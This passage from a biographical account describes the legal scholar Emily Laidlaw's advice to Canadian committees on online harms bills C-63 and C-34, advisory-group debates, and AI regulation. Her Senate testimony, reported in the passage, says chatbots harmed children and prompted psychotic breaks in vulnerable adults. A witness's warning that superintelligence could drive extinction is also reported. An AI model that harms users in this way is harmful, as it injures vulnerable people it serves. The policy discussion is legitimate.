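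Laidlaw is also an associate member of Martin-Bariteau's centre in Ottawa. The University of Ottawa named her its Rovinescu Visiting Scholar on Anti-Hate Speech for 2025–2026, and her Calgary profile still lists the post as current. She sits on the boards of the National Cybersecurity Consortium, a non-profit that supports cybersecurity research and training, and the Canadian Internet Society, which works on internet policy. She has also served on the federal government's expert advisory group on online safety and testified before parliamentary committees.

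She has also returned to legal practice. She is a member of the Law Society of Alberta and runs her own law firm. Her Calgary profile does not name the firm or give the year she opened it.

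## Advice to government on online harms and AI, 2022 to 2026

"Online harms" is the Canadian policy term for injuries that online services cause or make worse, such as child sexual exploitation, incitement to violence and the sharing of intimate images without consent. In 2021 the federal government proposed to regulate these harms. Matthew Hatfield of OpenMedia, which campaigns for an open internet, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights (2024) that his group had seen the proposal as a blueprint for one of the most censored and surveilled internets in the democratic world. The government stopped and consulted again. In 2022 Canadian Heritage, the department responsible for culture, convened an expert advisory group on online safety, which Laidlaw co-chaired.

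### The 2022 expert advisory group

The group held nine workshops and finished on 10 June 2022. It was asked to advise on an online safety law and to identify where its members agreed and disagreed, but it did not have to reach a consensus. The Government of Canada's *Concluding Workshop Summary* (2022) reports the members' views without saying who held them, so Laidlaw's position has to be taken from what she said later.

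Members favoured a risk-based law built on a "duty to act responsibly". A service would have to identify and assess the risks it creates, take steps to reduce them, and report on both. It would then use what it learned in its next assessment.

This duty is different from an order to remove a post. If a video app keeps recommending extreme diets to a 13-year-old who once looked up a recipe, a removal order deals with only one video, and the app can recommend another like it. Under the duty, the company might be able to leave that video up, but it would have to find out why its system recommends such videos to children, reduce the risk and report what it had done.

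The members agreed that services should owe children a special duty, and that a regulator should be able to audit companies and fine them. They disagreed about much else:

- **Removal.** Some opposed compulsory removal of anything except, perhaps, explicit calls for violence and child sexual exploitation. Others wanted a wider duty and would rather companies removed too much than too little.
- **Monitoring.** Some thought that making services search for harmful content would be very hard to justify under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms. Others thought it could prevent violent attacks.
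- **Private messages.** Some wanted services to give users protective tools or to stop known child abuse images from spreading. Others thought privacy rights made regulation of private messages difficult to defend.
- **Detail.** Some wanted a broad duty, with codes of practice to fill it in over time. Others said that without specific obligations neither the companies nor the regulator would know what counted as compliance.

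### The ethics committee, December 2023

Laidlaw appeared before the Commons ethics committee on 4 December 2023, before the government had introduced a bill. She said she was not a fan of self-regulation but wanted to give companies room to find their own solutions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #95 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*. She recommended an online safety regulator, as independent of government as the Privacy Commissioner, to investigate companies, audit them and impose large fines. The regulator would also educate the public, as Australia's eSafety Commissioner does.

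Her proposed regulator resembled the Digital Rights Commission she had suggested for Britain in her thesis, but she now made audits and fines more central. She told the MPs that transparency alone was "meaningless". Her colleague Joel Reardon had reverse-engineered apps whose makers said they had put child protections in place, and found that many had not. She thought a regulator should have the power to look inside companies' technology, because it was not enough to wait for researchers to discover such failures and for a scandal to follow.

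The committee also asked about Bill C-27, which combined privacy reform with a proposed AI act. Laidlaw wanted Parliament to remove the AI act from the bill and rework it, and she objected to placing its commissioner inside the federal industry department. She supported the Privacy Commissioner's amendments to the rest of the bill, but thought it relied too heavily on users' consent. She said some ways of collecting data should be "no-go zones" because they were wholly inappropriate.

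Laidlaw told the committee that Canada still had a "late-mover advantage" because it could learn from the European Union and the United Kingdom. She estimated that it had about a year before it fell badly behind.

### Part 1 of Bill C-63

The government introduced Bill C-63 on 26 February 2024. Part 1, the proposed Online Harms Act, would have required social media companies to reduce the risk of exposure to seven kinds of harmful content and to explain their plans for doing so. A new Digital Safety Commission would have enforced these duties. Parts 2 and 3 would have amended criminal and human rights law to address hate. They drew so much criticism that the justice minister announced in late 2024 that he would separate them from the rest of the bill.

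Laidlaw supported the separation. She called the bill's proposed maximum sentence of life imprisonment for hate-motivated offences "wholly disproportionate" for a speech crime. She also doubted the need for a new court order against people who others feared would commit a hate offence, and wanted much wider consultation on it.

On 18 November 2024 Laidlaw explained to the House of Commons Standing Committee on Canadian Heritage (2024) why a law on social media could protect free expression as well as limit it. Canadian courts had generally assumed that people were free to speak if the government did not interfere. She called this assumption false, repeating her earlier argument about private gatekeepers to legislators who now had a bill to consider.

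She also warned the committee about "jawboning", or informal government pressure on companies to remove content. For instance, police who suspect that a post is criminal hate speech may report it to the platform as a breach of the company's own rules, and the company then decides what to do. Laidlaw did not think this generally amounted to state suppression of lawful speech, but she said informal measures always risk being or appearing illegitimate. Her criticism of the Internet Watch Foundation had started from a similar worry.

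Her fullest defence of Part 1 came before the justice committee on 9 December 2024. She described three levels of duty, which she said reflected the advisory group's recommendations. Companies would have to remove only child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. CJME, a radio station, reports that the deadline for content that sexually victimises a child was 24 hours. At the next level, companies would have to build protections for children into their products, an approach known as safety by design. The general duty to act responsibly would cover all seven kinds of content but would not require companies to remove any of it.

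Laidlaw liked this structure because it reserved the greatest interference with expression for the worst material and resembled European and British law closely enough for regulators to work together. She preferred "duty to act responsibly" to the British "duty of care" because the British phrase is a concept from tort law and could confuse a court about what Parliament had meant.

She did not want the bill passed unchanged, and called three amendments crucial:

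1. Companies should have to consider fundamental rights when they decide how to reduce risk, as they do under European and British law.
2. The duties should expressly cover the way algorithms work and what companies disclose about them. The bill dealt with this only loosely.
3. The child protection rules should follow the best interests of the child. She would narrow the category of content that induces children to harm themselves, so that it did not catch children exploring their identity, and add addictive design to the listed harms.

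Anaïs Bussières McNicoll, testifying for the Canadian Civil Liberties Association, showed the committee why the first amendment mattered. She thought the general duty was so vague that companies would meet it as cheaply as they could, perhaps by monitoring users or letting opaque algorithms delete posts. The duty could therefore lead to removals without requiring them. Laidlaw accepted the risk and wanted companies' safety plans to explain how they had weighed privacy and expression. Hatfield went further and wanted both the companies and the regulator to show in written assessments that any effect on rights was small and proportionate. Those assessments would give a court something more concrete to review than a duty to have "due regard" for rights.

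Some Conservative MPs objected to the regulator itself. They preferred Bill C-412, a private member's bill that relied on updated offences and a defined list of duties for platforms. Laidlaw answered that neither better versions of existing laws nor the courts would be enough alone. She argued that a regulator could work with industry and affected communities, and act quickly on the worst content.

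She was otherwise cautious about enlarging the bill. She would consider adding identity fraud to its list of harms. As in her statement to the foreign interference inquiry, she would leave out disinformation, partly because a new regulator would have limited capacity. When an MP asked whether she still believed, as she had written, that the bill "gets the big things right", she said "100%". The bill died when Parliament was prorogued the following month.

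### The group reconvenes

The government brought the advisory group back in March 2026, after a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and reports that the attacker had used ChatGPT. The Government of Canada (2026) did not mention the shooting in its announcement. It said it wanted advice on a "limited and targeted" set of issues that had emerged since 2022, including AI, chatbots and AI companions. Laidlaw was one of 11 members. They met the culture minister, Marc Miller, on 11 March.

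She made the connection to Tumbler Ridge herself on 15 April, in evidence to the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications (2026). She said the shooting had raised questions about how a chatbot company flags troubling conversations and what it does about them. The advisory group had discussed chatbots two days earlier. Her own view was that chatbots belonged under online harms law as well as general AI law, because they could injure people directly. Some had harmed children, and some had prompted psychotic breaks in vulnerable adults. She wanted their makers to have special duties to design for safety, protect children and deal with dangerous content.

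### Risk management and no-go zones

The Senate committee was studying AI in the communications industry, and Laidlaw spent most of her time describing gaps in Canadian law. The privacy statute was outdated, and no law dealt specifically with AI. She saw privacy as the foundation of regulation, because AI relies on data, with cybersecurity and then risk management built on it. Under risk management, companies would assess their products before release, monitor them afterwards, act on problems and report to an oversight body. Other countries were developing similar duties, so adopting them could make it easier for Canadian companies to sell abroad and for governments to cooperate against firms that none of them controlled alone.

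She compared this to the rules of the road and rejected releasing products first and adding security later. But she warned against overcomplicated rules, since innovators had told her they mainly wanted to know what was expected of them. Until Parliament could legislate, she suggested that government and industry agree on codes of practice. She thought the government's consultation on AI the previous autumn had been too hurried and had heard from too narrow a group. She wanted a broader one but admitted that this made her uneasy, because Canada needed to act quickly.

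Laidlaw told Senator Donna Dasko that risk management also has a built-in limit, because it assumes that people can accept a certain rate of error. Where they cannot, she wanted "no-go zones". She had used the phrase in 2023 for certain ways of collecting data. Now she applied it to AI more broadly, but did not list the uses she would prohibit or say who should decide.

She raised the idea partly in response to the other witness, Connor Leahy, US director of ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. Leahy had told the senators that companies were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people in every relevant field, and that it could drive humanity to extinction. He wanted Canada to recognise the threat publicly and start negotiating an international ban. Laidlaw called the threats he described "sobering", and later said that he was "terrifying"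 her too. She said the threats were a reason to think about no-go zones.

Laidlaw did not adopt Leahy's forecast or his proposed ban. When a senator asked how to stop rogue states and other actors, she agreed that only governments acting together could do it, but she did not expect all of them to cooperate. She thought the nearest realistic option was for like-minded countries to pass compatible laws. Leahy thought nobody yet knew how to make such a system safe, so a law requiring companies to assess and reduce its risks would not have resolved his objection.

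### Deepfakes and age limits

Laidlaw had already worked on deepfakes in the civil claim for intimate images that she and Hilary Young designed. She told the Senate committee that creating and sharing an intimate deepfake was still not a crime in Canada, though Bill C-16 would make it one. Even then, she said, criminal law would not cover much of the damage, because some of the worst deepfakes are legal. She had made a similar point about disinformation to the convoy inquiry.

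In her research she calls the result "slow violence", meaning harm that is gradual, hidden in plain sight and rooted in existing inequalities. Some members of the 2022 advisory group had used the same phrase for conspiracy theories, which can radicalise people over time even though the individual posts may break no rule. She therefore favoured duties on platforms, such as labelling synthetic media, setting policies on impersonation and following special rules during elections or crises. But such gradual harm is hard to measure, and a regulator might struggle to tell whether a company's precautions were working.

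The senators also pressed her on age limits. Members of the governing Liberal Party had just debated a motion to keep children off ChatGPT and similar systems, and Australia had already banned social media accounts for under-16s. Laidlaw was "not entirely against bans", especially for children under 13, whose developing minds she wanted to protect from manipulation. She could see a case for allowing them to use chatbots only in classrooms or with a parent. She thought a complete ban was much harder to justify for teenagers, because they use these tools to study and need to learn to use them safely before they leave home.

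Laidlaw attached two conditions to a ban. She considered it pointless without safety by design, which would also protect adults and would continue to protect children once they reached the permitted age. Because a ban would require age checks, she said the government would also have to insist on the best privacy and security standards. In some cases she would start by estimating users' ages instead of verifying them. Senator Julie Miville-Dechêne objected that no system is perfect and that the aim was to reduce harm. Laidlaw agreed, and said she had always criticized the idea that an imperfect measure was not worth trying.

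### Bill C-34

Miller introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, on 10 June 2026. The Government of Canada (2026) presented it as a way to make online services prevent harm, because existing laws mostly address harm after it occurs. The bill revives much of Part 1 of Bill C-63 and extends it to AI chatbots, as Laidlaw had recommended in the Senate. She was one of many people advising the government, so the resemblance does not show how much she influenced the bill.

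According to the Government of Canada's *Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act*, the main duties of services would be to identify risks, take measures against some of them, build in age-appropriate safety features, let users block and flag content, and publish digital safety plans. A Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules. The bill lists seven kinds of harmful content, according to *New act will prevent children under the age of 16 from having accounts on social media services*. Three mainly concern children: sexual victimisation (including the revictimisation of survivors), bullying, and encouragement to self-harm. The other four are intimate material shared without permission, hatred, incitement to violence, and terrorism or violent extremism.

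The bill also bans social media accounts for children under 16. Canadian Lawyer's *Details are vague about how Bill C-34 will ban kids from social media and keep them safe online* reports that they could still use chatbots, with some guardrails. In The Tyee's *How Age Restricting Social Media May Play Out* (2026), Laidlaw called the Canadian plan a "middle-of-the-road approach" compared with bans elsewhere. She expected children to get around the ban, and noted that they would still be vulnerable at 16, when they could lawfully join.

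A social media service can win an exemption from the ban once the Commission approves its safety plan. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) describes this order as ban first, exempt later, which is a problem because the ban could take effect before the Commission is running. A service with good protections would then still have to exclude under-16s and check its users' ages. Many adults would pass the check based on their search and posting history, but anyone close to 16 would need photo identification or a face scan.

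Laidlaw advised the Commons heritage committee to delay the ban until the Commission could assess companies' plans and grant exemptions. Fewer people would have to prove their age, but children would keep their accounts for longer on services that were not yet safe, and companies would lose one reason to submit their plans quickly.

She also asked MPs to specify in the bill that every safety plan must address addictive design, content recommendation systems, content moderation and "interactive safeguards", so companies would know from the start what the Commission expected. She had made a similar request for Bill C-63, asking Parliament to spell out duties on algorithms and addictive design.

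Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, also supports the bill's duty to act responsibly and its design duty for children, but he would remove the ban. In his evidence of 1 December, *Fixing the Safe Social Media Act*, Geist (2026) argued that early experience in Australia showed that many children evaded such limits, and that the Canadian version gave parents no say and was open to a constitutional challenge. France's Constitutional Council had struck down the core of a similar law in August. He also warned that face scans cannot reliably tell a 15-year-old from a 16-year-old and are less accurate for some racialised groups.

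Geist would put safety standards in the Act and restrict young people's access only to platforms that failed to meet them. Laidlaw would keep the general ban but delay it until services had a chance to be exempted. The two plans might produce much the same result if the Commission assessed every major service promptly, and would differ most if it were slow. A service still waiting for a decision would face no restriction under Geist's plan, but whether it faced the ban under Laidlaw's would depend on how long Parliament was willing to delay it.

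Laidlaw and Geist are closer on what the bill leaves open. Geist counted 50 key decisions left for later, 19 for cabinet and 31 for the Commission, including which platforms the bill covers and what design features those platforms must build. Even the age limit would apply only to services that cabinet names in regulations, as Geist (2026) had pointed out in June. Laidlaw's amendment would settle part of the design question and leave most of the rest, including the choice of platforms, to cabinet and the Commission. That is consistent with her earlier testimony, in which she treated what to put in the statute and what to leave to regulations as a hard choice for Parliament to debate.

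Geist (2026) wrote in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that the heritage committee had planned at least 16 hours of hearings from the week of 16 November. By 5 December it had one day of public testimony left and was due to consider amendments in the new year. According to *Government open to amending digital safety bill* (Karadeglija, 2026), Miller had told reporters he was open to "reasonable" changes. The Liberals have a majority, so the decision is largely his. At the committee, he did not say whether he would accept Laidlaw's list of design features. Conservative MPs did not ask his officials how they would avoid a ban taking effect before the exemptions.
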